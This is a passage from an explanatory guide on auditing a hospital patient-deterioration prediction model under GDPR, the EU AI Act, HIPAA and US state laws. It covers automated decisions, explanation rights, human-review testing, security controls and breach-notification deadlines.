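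Under the ruling, Article 22 is a prohibition that applies even if nobody objects. It has exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. Article 22(4) allows these decisions to use health data only with the patient's explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest. The health care exception in Article 9(2)(h), on which the German hospital relies for scoring, is not enough. If the deterioration score were an automated decision, the hospital would need a new legal ground, and an unconscious patient could not give consent.

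### From credit scores to ward alerts

The legal site Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the SCHUFA ruling depended on a factual finding about how strongly the banks relied on the score. An auditor therefore cannot go by the supplier's description of the product as "decision support" and has to find out what staff do after an alert.

A ward alert usually prompts a nurse to look at the patient, which leaves the treatment open, whereas a low credit score led banks to refuse the loan. The court was also concerned that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the borrower could not demand an explanation from SCHUFA, and the bank would not have one to give. This concern is weaker in the example, because the German hospital is the controller for the scoring and can require its processor to supply the information.

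The comparison with SCHUFA is closer for patients who never trigger an alert. In the supplier's original test, the model missed 760 of the 2,000 patients who deteriorated. If nurses check every patient every four hours whatever the score, a missed alert doesn't reduce the patient's ordinary care. But if the hospital saves staff time by checking low-scoring patients only every twelve hours, the score determines how often anyone sees them. Nobody reviews that choice, and the consequences could be fatal. Article 22 is more likely to cover this arrangement than the alerts. The same is true if the hospital uses the scores to decide who gets the last intensive care bed.

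The auditor should therefore ask for the staffing and observation policies from before and after the hospital introduced the model. A hospital may describe the model as an extra safety check even though it has removed some older checks.

### The Friuli health authorities

A regulator can penalise risk scoring without relying on Article 22. Portolano Cavallo's *Data protection enforcement in the healthcare* (2023) describes how three public health authorities in the Italian region of Friuli Venezia Giulia used algorithms to classify patients by their risk of complications from COVID-19, so that they could arrange suitable treatment early. After a doctor reported the practice, Italy's regulator, the Garante, found that the authorities had no appropriate legal basis, had not given patients all the necessary information and had not carried out a DPIA. It fined each of them €55,000 and ordered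 them to delete the processed data.

Enforcement Tracker, a database of GDPR fines, dates the decision on one of the three providers, Azienda Universitaria Friuli Occidentale, to 15 December 2022 and lists the relevant provisions as GDPR Articles 5(1)(a), 9, 14 and 35. MLex's *Three Italian healthcare providers receive GDPR fines* (2023) reported the announcement on 24 January 2023.

The authorities argued that prediction was part of ordinary care and so fell under Article 9(2)(h). Van Quathem reports in *Italian Garante Fines Three Hospitals Over Their Use of AI* that the Garante considered prediction separate from ordinary care and prevention, and so allowed only with the patient's specific informed consent. Van Quathem warns that this reading could affect many kinds of medical AI if other countries adopt it.

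The German hospital can reasonably answer that the Italian authorities profiled large numbers of people from their databases, while the deterioration model scores patients already in a hospital bed and alerts their nurse. Some regulators also accept AI as necessary for care. But the Garante's reasoning is broad, and a hospital in Italy would be unwise to rely on this distinction alone. Inside Privacy's *Italian Garante Issues Guidance on the Use of AI* reports a further recommendation that AI used for treatment should process data only when a health professional expressly requests it, whereas a model that scores every patient continuously processes data without such a request.

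The missing notice and DPIA are the easiest parts of the Friuli case for an auditor to check for elsewhere, because neither depends on how a regulator classifies prediction.

### What an explanation must contain

Patients subject to an automated decision under Article 22 can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice explained this phrase in *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a case about a mobile phone contract. An Austrian operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her credit too low. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain data about her equal weight, and the information it sent suggested that her credit was very good.

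The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company had actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step would satisfy this right, because neither is concise and intelligible. The complexity of the system does not excuse the controller from giving an explanation. The court suggested that it could be enough to tell a person how far different data would have changed the result.

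Suppliers often refuse to explain a model because it is a trade secret. Under the ruling, a controller that claims trade secrecy must give the information to the regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see. National law cannot automatically exclude access whenever a trade secret is involved. The German hospital's contract should therefore require the supplier to provide the information needed for an explanation, and to disclose the protected parts to a regulator or court if necessary.

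This right to an explanation depends on Article 22, so it may not cover an alert that a nurse properly assesses. The court's standard is still a good one for the hospital to use. For example, it could tell a patient:

> Your estimated risk was 31%, above our alert level of 25%. The main reason was your breathing rate of 26 breaths a minute. At 18 breaths a minute, with everything else the same, the estimate would have been 19% and the system would not have paged a nurse.

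The auditor can check the explanation by entering the patient's data into the test copy of the model, changing the breathing rate to 18 and seeing whether the score falls to 19%. The check matters because some explanation software uses a simpler approximation of the model, which can be wrong for an individual patient. Even a correct explanation describes only the model's behaviour. It does not show that the breathing rate caused the illness, and a patient whose breathing slowed would probably have other changes too.

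### The AI Act's duties and dates

The EU's AI Act will require much of this directly from suppliers and hospitals. It classes an AI system as high-risk if the system is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and the device needs a conformity assessment under EU device law by a notified body, an independent organisation that checks devices before sale. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* explains that this includes the vast majority of medical AI, because most such products need that assessment.

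Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires the supplier to give the hospital instructions that describe the system's purpose, accuracy and known risks, and explain how to interpret its output. Article 14 requires the system to be designed so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, watch for their own tendency to trust it too much, disregard its output and stop it. Under Article 26, the hospital must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The hospital must also monitor the system and retain the logs it controls for at least six months.

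These duties do not apply yet. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed them. The official text on EUR-Lex and the law firm note COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* give these dates:

| Duty | Date |
|---|---|
| Measures to support staff's understanding of AI (Article 4) | Since 2 February 2025; reworded from 27 July 2026 |
| Transparency for chatbots and AI-generated content (Article 50) | Since 2 August 2026, with a short transition for some existing systems |
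| High-risk duties for uses listed in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties for medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Existing high-risk systems intended for public authorities | Compliance by 2 August 2030 |

Other high-risk systems on the market before the relevant date come under the Act only if their design changes significantly afterwards. The supplier retrains its model regularly, so it should record what each new version changes. For a public hospital, this exemption ends in August 2030 even if the design has not changed.

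The dates for medical devices are fixed, but the duties could still be reduced. According to EUR-Lex, the European Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify where some of the Act's requirements can be limited because device law already gives equivalent protection. Taylor Wessing reports that the Commission also proposed in December 2025 to make device law the main framework for medical AI.

Article 86, the Act's own right to an explanation, covers only decisions that significantly affect someone and rely on high-risk systems listed in Annex III. That list includes emergency patient triage, but not medical devices in general. A model that ranks patients arriving in an emergency department may therefore fall under Article 86, while the same supplier's ward model probably does not. The duty in Article 26(11) to tell people about a system that makes or assists decisions about them is also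 limited to Annex III systems. The July amendments did not expressly postpone Article 86, but it depends on the high-risk classification, whose rules do not apply until December 2027. An auditor who wants to cite Article 86 before then should get legal advice first.

The duty in Article 4 already applies to the German hospital. The hospital must take measures suited to its staff and setting, but it does not have to guarantee that each nurse reaches a particular standard. A training session on what the deterioration score can miss would be relevant evidence of compliance.

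### Notice in the United States

Section 164.520 of the HIPAA Privacy Rule requires a hospital to give patients a notice of privacy practices that describes how the hospital may use PHI, with examples for treatment, payment and health care operations. The notice does not have to mention AI, so an auditor cannot record a HIPAA finding merely because the US hospital group's notice omits the model.

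Morgan Lewis advise organisations not to assume that their existing notices cover AI. This is sensible even where HIPAA requires no new wording, because section 164.502(i) forbids a hospital from using or disclosing PHI in ways inconsistent with its notice. If the group's notice promises to share records only with "the professionals treating you", the daily feed to the supplier breaks that promise. The auditor can then report that the group disclosed records contrary to its notice, even if the notice was not required to mention AI.

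#### Discrimination by decision tools

The main federal rule on the use of clinical models is 45 CFR 92.210, which HHS issued in 2024 under the non-discrimination section of the Affordable Care Act. It bars health programmes that receive federal money, including nearly every hospital, from discriminating through "patient care decision support tools" on the basis of race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability. Since 1 May 2025, the programmes have also had to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use these characteristics as inputs and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one. In October 2025, a federal court set aside the wider regulation's provisions on gender identity but left in place the duties concerning characteristics such as race, age and disability.

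The deterioration model uses age, so the US hospital group should have it on a list of such tools. The auditor asks who assessed the model, what the supplier disclosed about its performance in different patient groups, and what the hospital group did with the results. The rule does not require the hospital group to tell patients about the tool. OCR enforces both this rule and HIPAA, but a violation of the rule belongs in a separate part of the report because it is not a HIPAA finding.

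#### Certified record software

Federal rules on certified health record software require transparency towards clinicians rather than patients. Under 45 CFR 170.315(b)(11), adopted in HHS's 2024 HTI-1 rule, software that includes its developer's own predictive tool must let users see 31 items of information about that tool, including its intended use, training data and measures of validity and fairness. For a tool from another company, the software must be able to display this information, but the record software's developer does not have to obtain it. The supplier of the deterioration model therefore does not have to provide the information under this rule unless it also makes the record software.

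HHS's proposed HTI-5 rule of December 2025 would remove these "model card" requirements, so the auditor should check whether they still applied on the date under review. A US hospital can still require the same information by contract, and it would help nurses judge when the model is likely to be wrong.

#### California and Texas

California's AB 3030 has applied since 1 January 2025. A health facility that uses generative AI to write or speak to patients about clinical matters must tell them so and explain how to reach a human. The duty does not apply if a licensed or certified provider reads and reviews the message first. The law does not cover a deterioration score sent to a nurse. If the supplier later uses generative AI to turn the scores into patient messages, the auditor should look for the required notice or for evidence that a clinician reviewed each message.

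Texas law comes closer to covering the score itself. Under SB 1188, in force since 1 September 2025, practitioners who use AI for diagnosis, including recommendations based on a patient's record, must tell the patient and review the records that the AI creates. HB 149, in force since 1 January 2026, requires a provider that uses AI in a health service or treatment to disclose that use by the date the service begins, or as soon as reasonably possible in an emergency. The provision refers back to a disclosure that the person is "interacting" with AI, so it is less certain to apply to a model running in the background. A Texas hospital can avoid this uncertainty by plainly disclosing its use of AI in its admission papers.

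#### Recorded consultations at Sharp HealthCare

State law can also require consent where HIPAA does not. In November 2025 Jose Saucedo filed a proposed class action in San Diego Superior Court against the hospital group Sharp HealthCare. He alleges that, without his consent, Sharp used an AI tool that drafts clinical notes to record his appointment, and sent the recording to the tool's supplier. His complaint relies on California's laws on recording confidential conversations and on medical confidentiality. He also says his notes contained a statement that he had been told about the recording and had agreed to it, although neither had happened.

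These are allegations, not findings, so an auditor should check the docket for the case's current stage before relying on it. Whatever the outcome, an auditor can test for the problem alleged with the notes. If every one of 300 sampled notes contains the same sentence about consent, the software may have inserted it automatically. The auditor can ask patients whether anyone spoke to them about consent, and observe a few appointments with their permission.

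### How to test human review

Hospitals often answer questions about automated decisions by saying that a clinician is "in the loop". Guidelines that European data protection authorities adopted in 2018 require human involvement to be more than a token gesture. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

An auditor can test whether human review is meaningful by using the system's logs, the hospital's procedures and a simulation. The logs show how often staff disagree with the model and how long they take. The procedures and interviews show whether staff can realistically disagree. For example, if accepting an alert takes one tap but rejecting it requires a written reason and a senior nurse's approval, most nurses on a busy shift will accept. The auditor should also ask what happened to staff who rejected an alert and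 turned out to be wrong.

#### A thousand alerts

Suppose the German hospital's log for one month contains 1,000 alerts. Nurses accepted 990 and rejected 10, and the median time between opening an alert and responding was four seconds.

In at least half the cases, the nurse responded within four seconds, which is too short to read a chart, so the nurse did not review the patient's data on the screen first. But the nurse may have just left the bedside and already known why the system raised the alert. Some alerts may also be repeats about the same patient. The auditor should therefore look at the full range of response times, separate first alerts from repeats, and compare nurses and shifts.

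The 99% acceptance rate is hard to interpret without knowing how often the model was right. Suppose 300 of the 1,000 patients later deteriorated and 700 did not. Even if all ten rejections were correct, nurses rejected only 10 of 700 apparent false alarms, or 1.4%, which looks like automatic approval. But some of the 700 may have stayed well because a nurse responded to the alert, so the true number of false alarms could be much lower.

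What matters most is what the "accept" button does. The hospital might use it in either of these ways:

| After the nurse accepts | What the records show | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| The nurse examines the patient | New vital signs within 15 minutes for 940 of the 990 alerts; a call to a doctor for 380 | Nurses, who judged that 610 alerts did not need a doctor |
| The system orders a transfer to intensive care | 985 transfers | In practice, the model |

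In the first case, accepting an alert means "I will go and look", so a nurse who accepted all 1,000 would be doing the job properly. The review happens at the bedside, and the log does not measure it. The 50 alerts without new vital signs need an explanation, but the figures are not evidence that the score alone determines treatment. In the second case, the four seconds are the whole review, and the pattern resembles the banks' behaviour in SCHUFA. A transfer also affects the patient significantly, since it can lead to invasive treatment, and it can take a bed from someone else.

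A high rejection rate does not prove that human review is effective. Nurses who reject 60% of alerts may be judging each one carefully, or they may have stopped paying attention because the system pages them too often.

To find out whether nurses can recognise a bad alert, the auditor can run a simulation away from the wards. Twenty nurses each see several sound alerts and one that rests on an obvious error, such as a potassium result of 7.1 when the laboratory reported 4.1. If none of the twenty notices the error, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 14% of nurses would notice it, using the same formula as for clean admissions and assuming that the twenty are a random sample. The simulation includes sound alerts because a nurse who rejected everything would otherwise get a perfect score. People tend to be more careful when they know someone is testing them, so a good result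 is less informative than a bad one.

If the German hospital's system orders transfers and the hospital has neither explicit consent nor a suitable law, the auditor can report a finding under Article 22. If nurses examine the patients, the log does not support that finding. But if the hospital's only evidence of human review is the 990 acceptances, it has not shown that Article 22 does not apply, and the auditor can report this under the accountability duty in Article 24.

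The same log from the US hospital group would not support a HIPAA finding, because HIPAA does not require a person to review a model's output. The auditor should still tell the hospital group about the log. Four-second approvals of output from a tool that misses more deteriorating patients in one ethnic group than in others would be poor evidence of reasonable efforts under section 92.210.

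## Risk assessment, security controls and breach reporting

The alert log that records how nurses use the deterioration model contains patient data that could be stolen. HIPAA and GDPR require organisations to assess such risks in writing, protect the data accordingly and report breaches. The auditor can check whether the risk assessment, safeguards and breach reports are consistent with each other. For example, if the supplier rates stolen passwords as a serious risk, its login system should guard against their use.

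### The risk analysis and the DPIA

HIPAA's risk analysis, under section 164.308(a)(1)(ii)(A), covers threats to electronic PHI, such as theft, tampering and loss. GDPR's DPIA, under Article 35, covers harm to people. If a model misses more deteriorating patients in one ethnic group than in others, the DPIA should cover the problem, but the risk analysis need not, because nobody has stolen or altered any data.

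| | Risk analysis | DPIA |
|---|---|---|
| Who must do it | Covered entity and business associate, each for the PHI it holds | Controller, with the processor's help |
| When | Regularly, with no fixed interval | Before the processing starts |
| Whether the use is necessary | Not covered | Must be assessed |
| Outside involvement | HHS can demand to see it | Controller must consult the regulator if a high risk remains |

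The German hospital needs a DPIA because it uses health data on a large scale. Under Article 35(7), the DPIA must describe the processing and its purposes, assess whether the processing is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks to patients, and set out the measures that will reduce those risks. The hospital must also ask its data protection officer for advice, if it has one. A single DPIA can cover both training and live scoring, but it should assess them separately because they put different patients at risk.

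HIPAA prescribes no format for the risk analysis. Under HHS's 2010 guidance, an organisation should identify where its electronic PHI is, what could go wrong, what protection exists, and how likely and serious each problem would be. Sidley infers from recent settlements that OCR also looks for a current inventory of equipment and software, a named person responsible for each risk and a deadline for dealing with it. A useful entry for the example might read: "Anyone with an engineer's password can copy the training set, because the notebook server requires no second login step. The likelihood and impact are both high. The head of engineering will add a second step by 30 June."

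For a clinical model, the auditor would expect both documents to cover:

- forgotten copies in notebooks, caches and annotation files
- theft of the model file, or repeated queries by someone trying to learn about patients
- tampering with training records or the model file, which could change patients' scores
- failure of the live feed while nurses are relying on alerts

The DPIA should also deal with missed emergencies, unequal accuracy, nurses trusting the score too much and patients not knowing about the model. According to HHS's *The Security Rule*, small and medium-sized practices and business associates can use a free risk assessment tool. The supplier could start with this tool but would probably have to add the risks facing the model file.

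### Signs that someone wrote the document later

In April 2026, OCR settled with a company over a breach that the company had reported in May 2020. An organisation may therefore have to prove what its risk analysis contained almost six years earlier, which gives it a reason to alter an old document or fabricate one.

Anachronisms are the clearest sign of backdating. The German hospital sent its records in September 2023. If its DPIA is dated August 2023 but cites the Health Data Use Act of March 2024, someone wrote or changed it later. The same is true of a risk analysis that lists a server if the invoices show that the supplier first rented it the following year.

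Other signs are weaker. A document written during planning usually contains open questions and unfinished measures, while one written afterwards tends to describe every measure as complete and may match the final system exactly, including features added late. A careful team could produce such a document honestly, so the auditor should ask what the assessment changed. If nobody can name a variable the hospital dropped or a control it added as a result, the assessment may have been a formality.

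A late DPIA is still worth having, but it does not remove the finding for the months when the hospital processed data without one. The hospital is also better off dating it accurately, because a backdated document makes the auditor doubt the rest of the file.

### When retraining requires a new assessment

Section 164.308(a)(8) of the HIPAA Security Rule requires a periodic evaluation of security, and another when changes in the organisation's environment or operations affect the security of electronic PHI (*Administrative safeguards*, Code of Federal Regulations, 2021). Article 35(11) of GDPR requires a controller to review processing against its DPIA at least when the risk changes. Neither law mentions retraining, so the kind of change matters more than the number of times the supplier has retrained the model.

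| Change | Risk analysis | DPIA |
|---|---|---|
| Same variables and hospitals, newer admissions | Confirm that it still applies | Confirm that it still applies |
| Nursing notes added to the inputs | Update | Update |
| Move to another cloud host | Update | Update if the risk to patients changes |
| Written explanations added to alerts | Update | Update |
| Nurses check low-scoring patients less often | Usually no change | Update |

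The last change involves no new data or software, so the supplier's engineers may never hear of it. The auditor should ask ward staff as well as the developers what has changed since the last assessment.

For routine retraining, a short signed note with each model version is enough if it records what changed and why the existing assessments still apply. Twelve identical notes in a year suggest that nobody is checking whether the assessments still apply. According to Sidley, OCR's corrective plans require a new risk analysis every year. HIPAA does not set an interval, but a yearly analysis is sensible for a supplier whose system changes often.

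### Access to the training environment

Section 164.312(a) requires a system to allow access only to people and programs that have been granted access rights. The auditor compares the list of accounts with the list of current staff and their jobs. Suppose four of the 31 people who can open the supplier's live data have left the company. Removing leavers' accounts is an addressable control, so before reporting a finding, the auditor checks whether the supplier documented a reason for not doing so and used an alternative. If six engineers also share an account called "ml-team", a documented reason and an alternative would not excuse it, because a unique identifier for each user is a required control.

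Access by programs needs as much attention as access by people. A program that trains a model often logs in to the database by itself, and engineers sometimes write its password into the code, where anyone who can read the repository can use it. The auditor can search the repository, including old versions, for passwords and access keys and, with permission, test whether they still work.

### Activity logs

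Section 164.312(b) requires mechanisms that record and examine activity in systems containing electronic PHI. The rule does not specify what the logs must record or how often someone must review them, according to a regulatory text hosted by the security company Ordr. The organisation has to decide both from its risk analysis, so the auditor compares its logging and review practices with that analysis. If the analysis lists bulk copying of the training set as a high risk, the logs should record large exports and someone should review those records.

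Security software needs to alert staff to an intrusion as well as record it, as a breach at Perry Johnson, a group of medical transcription and coding companies, illustrates. *Medical services company settles with 4 states over 2023 hack* (Smalley, 2026) reports that hackers entered the company's systems with an employee's login and took data on more than 13 million people. According to the New York Attorney General, the company did not use multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity such as a code from a phone. Its software recorded the hackers' movements but did not alert the security team, and the theft continued for two months. The company agreed to pay four states $300,000 and will owe another $9.7 million if it fails to make the security changes they require.

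An auditor can test whether the supplier records and reviews data exports by adding records for 5,000 invented patients to its training database, then exporting them at 2 a.m. from an ordinary engineer's account. One senior manager should know about the test. Afterwards, the auditor checks whether the log shows the export and how long it took for somebody to ask about it. If the log is complete but nobody has asked about the export after a week, the supplier is recording activity but not reviewing it.

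The logs should also cover downloads of the model file and queries to the model. Someone trying to find out whether a patient's record is in the training data may send many nearly identical records, which a hospital would not normally do. These logs contain patient data too, so they need access limits and a deletion date.

### Encryption and addressable controls

Encryption and automatic logoff are both addressable controls under the present Security Rule (Code of Federal Regulations, 2020). An organisation can therefore leave out either one, but section 164.306(d) requires it to document its reason and, where reasonable, use an equivalent alternative (Code of Federal Regulations, *Security standards*, 2020).

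Suppose the US hospital group does not log nurses off after two idle minutes because they may need the alert screen in an emergency. It records this reason, sets a longer period and gives nurses badges that lock the screen when they walk away. This is a good use of the rule. If the supplier leaves its training database unencrypted and records only that "encryption slows training", the auditor should ask how much slower training was and when someone measured it. If nobody measured it, or the supplier has no alternative protection, the auditor can report a finding.

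Section 164.306(e) requires organisations to review their security measures and modify them as needed, so a reason that justified a security decision in 2019 may no longer be valid.

When a supplier says that it encrypts everything, the auditor checks the backups, laptops, feature caches and model file as well as the main database, and asks who holds the keys. Disk encryption protects the data on a stolen disk, but it would not stop an intruder with an engineer's password, because the system decrypts the data for anyone who logs in.

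### Separating training from live use

Neither law explicitly requires separate systems for training and live scoring, but separation is an obvious way to reduce risks that a supplier ought to have identified. Data scientists install a lot of experimental software, and a fault in one package should not give an outsider access to current inpatients' data. Somebody who can alter the live model could also suppress alerts without changing a patient's record.

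The auditor asks an engineer to try to reach the scoring server and the hospital's record system from the training environment, using an ordinary account. Each attempt should fail. The auditor also calculates the checksum of the model file on the scoring server and compares it with the checksum of the version the hospital validated. A checksum is a short code that changes if the file changes, so a mismatch means the wards are using a different file, whether because of an attack or a careless update.

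The 12-month store is the most likely weak point, because data enter it from the live system and leave it for training. A one-way transfer of selected fields is much safer than an account with access to both the live system and the training environment.

### Suppliers and Article 32

The Security Rule does not expressly require the US hospital group to test whether the supplier keeps the security promises in its business associate agreement, but Sidley warns that agreements without technical verification may carry increasing regulatory risk. GDPR goes further by allowing a controller to use only processors that provide "sufficient guarantees" of suitable measures. The German hospital should therefore have evidence of the supplier's security, such as the results of a recent penetration test (an attempted break-in by specialists) and proof that the supplier fixed the faults found.

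Article 32 of GDPR requires controllers and processors to provide security appropriate to the risk, taking into account the state of the art and the cost. It lists pseudonymisation, encryption, the ability to restore data promptly after an incident, and regular testing of the measures. GDPR has no equivalent of HIPAA's distinction between required and addressable controls, so the German hospital cannot rely on a formal procedure for replacing one measure with another and has to show that its overall protection is adequate.

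The two laws can therefore lead to different findings about the same login page. A supplier that protects the records of all 400,000 admissions with only a password will find this hard to defend under Article 32, because multi-factor login is cheap and common. The Security Rule requires the supplier to verify users' identity but does not name multi-factor login, so the auditor would need to show that a password alone was not a reasonable and appropriate safeguard. This is easier if the supplier's own risk analysis rated stolen passwords as a high risk and nobody acted on it, since section 164.308(a)(1)(ii)(B) requires measures that reduce identified risks to a reasonable level.

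To test restoration, the auditor asks the supplier to rebuild the scoring service on a spare server from a backup. If the rebuild takes two days instead of the planned four hours, the hospitals need to know how nurses would monitor patients in the meantime.

### What the proposed Security Rule would add

HHS's proposal of January 2025 would make most of these controls explicit. Clark Hill's *HHS Moves HIPAA Security Rule Overhaul to Long-Term Agenda* (2026) describes it as the most significant revision in more than a decade. Organisations would have to:

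- keep an inventory of their technology and a map of how electronic PHI moves through it
- encrypt electronic PHI and use multi-factor login, with limited exceptions
- scan for vulnerabilities every six months and carry out a penetration test every year
- divide their networks so that an intruder in one part cannot easily reach the others
- audit their own compliance with the Security Rule every year
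- obtain yearly written verification of their business associates' technical safeguards

HHS explained in the proposal that the inventory would include AI software that handles electronic PHI. The risk analysis would have to consider what PHI the software uses and who receives its output. Because the proposal would leave no addressable controls, the supplier could no longer justify an unencrypted training database by documenting its reasons.

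HHS received more than 4,000 comments on the proposed rule, according to Clark Hill, some from people worried about the burden on small and rural providers. Sidley cites OCR's estimate that compliance would cost over $9 billion in the first year and about $6 billion in each of the next four. HHS may therefore narrow the rule before finalising it. Organisations would have 240 days from publication to comply, so even if HHS meets its July 2027 target, no one would have to comply before late February 2028.

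### The ransomware settlements of 2026

OCR already expects some of this under the existing rule. The table lists seven ransomware settlements that OCR announced between April and October 2026. In each, it alleged that the organisation had not done a proper risk analysis.

| Organisation | Announced | Payment | Other alleged failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regional Women's Health Group | April | $320,000 | None listed |
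| Assured Imaging | April | $375,000 | Impermissible disclosure; late notice to patients |
| Consociate | April | $225,000 | None listed |
| Star Group health plan | April | $245,000 | Impermissible disclosure |
| Spencer Gifts health plan | June | $450,000 | Inadequate policies |
| OSF Healthcare | July | $552,250 | Impermissible disclosure; late notice to patients and HHS |
| Lehigh Valley Health Network | October | $800,000 | No regular review of system activity; impermissible disclosure; late notice to patients and HHS |

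HHS announced the April settlements together, for a total of $1,165,000, and those with Spencer Gifts' health plan and OSF separately. *Ransomware Fallout* (Fisher, 2026) describes the Lehigh Valley case, in which hackers published clinical photographs of patients. The network had already paid $65 million to settle a class action, so the OCR payment was a small part of the cost.

The payments are not proportional to the number of people affected. Star Group's plan paid about $26 per person affected (9,316 people), while Assured Imaging paid about $1.50 (244,813 people). These are negotiated settlements, and OCR does not publish enough detail to predict future settlements.

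The settlements also do not prove that a risk analysis would have prevented the attacks. OCR has a programme for finding inadequate analyses, so it is likely to find many. The risk analysis still matters to an auditor because OCR asks for it after a breach, including from business associates such as Consociate. The supplier in the example is also a business associate. Consociate's corrective plan requires a risk analysis covering all its facilities, with a full inventory, vulnerability scans and penetration testing.

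### What counts as a breach

Under HIPAA, any acquisition, access, use or disclosure of PHI that the Privacy Rule does not permit is presumed to be a breach. The organisation can rebut this presumption by documenting a low probability that someone has compromised the PHI. Its assessment must consider at least four factors:

1. the nature and extent of the PHI, including how easily someone could identify the patients
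2. who used the PHI or received it
3. whether anyone actually acquired or viewed it
4. how far the organisation has reduced the risk

The notification duty has narrow exceptions for some honest mistakes by staff, and it covers only unsecured PHI. ASHA's *HIPAA Security Technical Safeguards*, a guide from an association of speech and hearing professionals, explains that intercepting properly encrypted data does not trigger the duty. This exemption does not apply if the thief also has the key.

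GDPR defines a personal data breach as a breach of security that leads to the loss, destruction or alteration of personal data, or to unauthorised disclosure or access. The controller must notify the regulator unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. If the risk is high, the controller must also tell the people affected. It must document every breach, including those it does not report.

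These definitions lead to different results for the example's training exports. The US hospital group sent nursing notes that its waiver did not cover. HIPAA presumes that this was a breach, even though no one broke into a system. The group could point out that the recipient was a known company that already protects its patient data under contract, but it would still have to explain what happened to the names in the notes and to the model trained on those notes. The German hospital's transfer may have been unlawful, but it was probably not a breach of security, because the hospital meant to send the records and they reached the intended recipient.

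An auditor who finds such a disclosure should tell the hospital immediately rather than wait for the final report. HIPAA's 60-day notification period starts when the hospital knows of the breach, or would have known with reasonable diligence.

### Breaches peculiar to models

#### Output that shows another patient's data

Suppose the supplier adds written explanations, and one of them shows a nurse at a different American hospital what appear to be the surname and diagnosis of a patient from the training data. The supplier must first check whether the details are real, since a language model can invent a plausible patient. If they are real, the disclosure is presumed to be a breach.

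Two of the four factors suggest a compromise, since the explanation identifies the patient and the nurse has read it, but the nurse also has a professional duty of confidentiality and can confirm that no copy remains. For a single viewing, the hospital might reasonably conclude that the probability of compromise is low. However, the model may have shown the same text to others, so the supplier needs to search all the explanations it has produced, which it can do only if it kept them.

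#### Patient data in a chatbot

An engineer who pastes a faulty patient record into a public chatbot makes an impermissible disclosure if the chatbot's operator has no business associate agreement with the supplier. The operator owes the patient no duty under HIPAA, and signing an agreement afterwards does not make the earlier disclosure lawful.

The supplier should find out whether the operator stored the conversation, let its staff read it or used it for training. Written confirmation that the operator deleted this conversation is better evidence than a general privacy policy. If the operator has already used the record for training, deleting the conversation reduces the risk much less. For a German patient, the supplier must tell the hospital without undue delay, and the hospital then decides whether to notify its regulator.

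#### Stolen weights

If someone steals the model file, the earlier tests on the weights can help the organisations determine whether it reveals anything about patients. Those tests exposed 40 German and 90 American patients. The thief would generally need to have a patient's record already to learn that the patient was in the training data, which supports a finding of low probability of compromise under HIPAA. Losing a model that reproduces nursing notes would be much more serious.

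Training 200 copies of the model for a membership test may take longer than the 72 hours GDPR allows for reporting a breach. The supplier should therefore test each version before release and keep the results. A hospital that does not know what a stolen model file contains will find it hard to show that the theft is unlikely to put anyone at risk. The hospital should also keep a list of the exposed patients, because it cannot work out whom to notify from the file alone.

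### Deadlines for a breach discovered on 1 March

GDPR gives the controller 72 hours, where feasible, to notify the regulator after becoming aware of a breach. It can send the details in stages, and must explain any delay. HIPAA requires a hospital to notify patients without unreasonable delay and within 60 calendar days of discovery. Suppose both hospitals discover a breach at 10 a.m. on Monday 1 March 2027:

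| Notice | Deadline |
|---|---|
| GDPR, to the regulator | 10 a.m. on 4 March |
| GDPR, to patients at high risk | Without undue delay |
| HIPAA, to patients | 30 April at the latest |
| HIPAA, to HHS, if 500 or more people are affected | 30 April at the latest |
| HIPAA, to HHS, if fewer are affected | 29 February 2028 |

The US group must also notify the media by 30 April if the breach affects more than 500 residents of one state. The 60 days are a maximum, so if the group has every name and address by 20 March, it cannot simply wait until the end of April.

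OCR has seldom penalised late notice, according to Fisher, but it alleged this failure in three of the seven settlements above. Lehigh Valley discovered its breach in February 2023 and reported it on 15 May, at least 16 days late.

The deadlines may change if the supplier discovers the breach first. Suppose it does so on 1 March but tells the hospitals on 10 March. The German hospital normally becomes aware when its processor informs it, so its deadline is 13 March, although the supplier will struggle to justify the nine-day delay. The US group's deadline moves to 9 May, unless the supplier is legally its agent. In that case, the supplier's knowledge counts as the group's, and the deadline remains 30 April. Whether the supplier is an agent depends largely on how much control the group has over the supplier's work.

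#### The Council's proposal

In October 2026, the Council of the EU agreed a position that would extend the notification deadline from 72 hours to 96 and require controllers to notify the regulator only of breaches likely to cause a high risk, as Cornelißen reports. For the breach in the example, the deadline would be 10 a.m. on 5 March. According to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, controllers would report through a national portal rather than the single EU portal that the Commission wanted.

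The higher threshold would matter more than the extra day, because a regulator might never hear about a chatbot disclosure that put a few patients at moderate risk. *Bruselas quiere simplificar el RGPD* (2026), an analysis on the Spanish news site Diario Sabemos, stresses that no obligation has changed yet, so a German hospital that takes 90 hours to report a breach today needs a good reason for the delay.

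#### Checking past incidents

For each breach in the hospitals' and supplier's incident registers, the auditor looks for the earliest sign, such as a helpdesk ticket or a security alert. If a nurse reported a stranger's name in an explanation on 1 March and the register gives 19 March as the date of discovery, the auditor recalculates the deadlines from the nurse's report. HIPAA treats a hospital as knowing what its staff know. GDPR allows a short investigation to establish whether a breach has occurred, but 18 days is too long.

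An empty incident register may mean that staff do not recognise incidents. The auditor can test this by giving a ward nurse an invented model explanation that contains another patient's surname, late on a Friday afternoon, and asking the nurse to report it in the usual way. If the report reaches the privacy office only on Monday morning, most of GDPR's 72-hour notification period has already passed.

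## Auditing one system under both laws and reporting the result

HIPAA and GDPR both apply to the deterioration model, but they differ at each stage:

| Issue | Training | Deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Legal ground | HIPAA: authorisation, waiver or de-identified data. GDPR: Article 6 basis and Article 9 exception | HIPAA: treatment. GDPR: the same two requirements, usually easier to meet |
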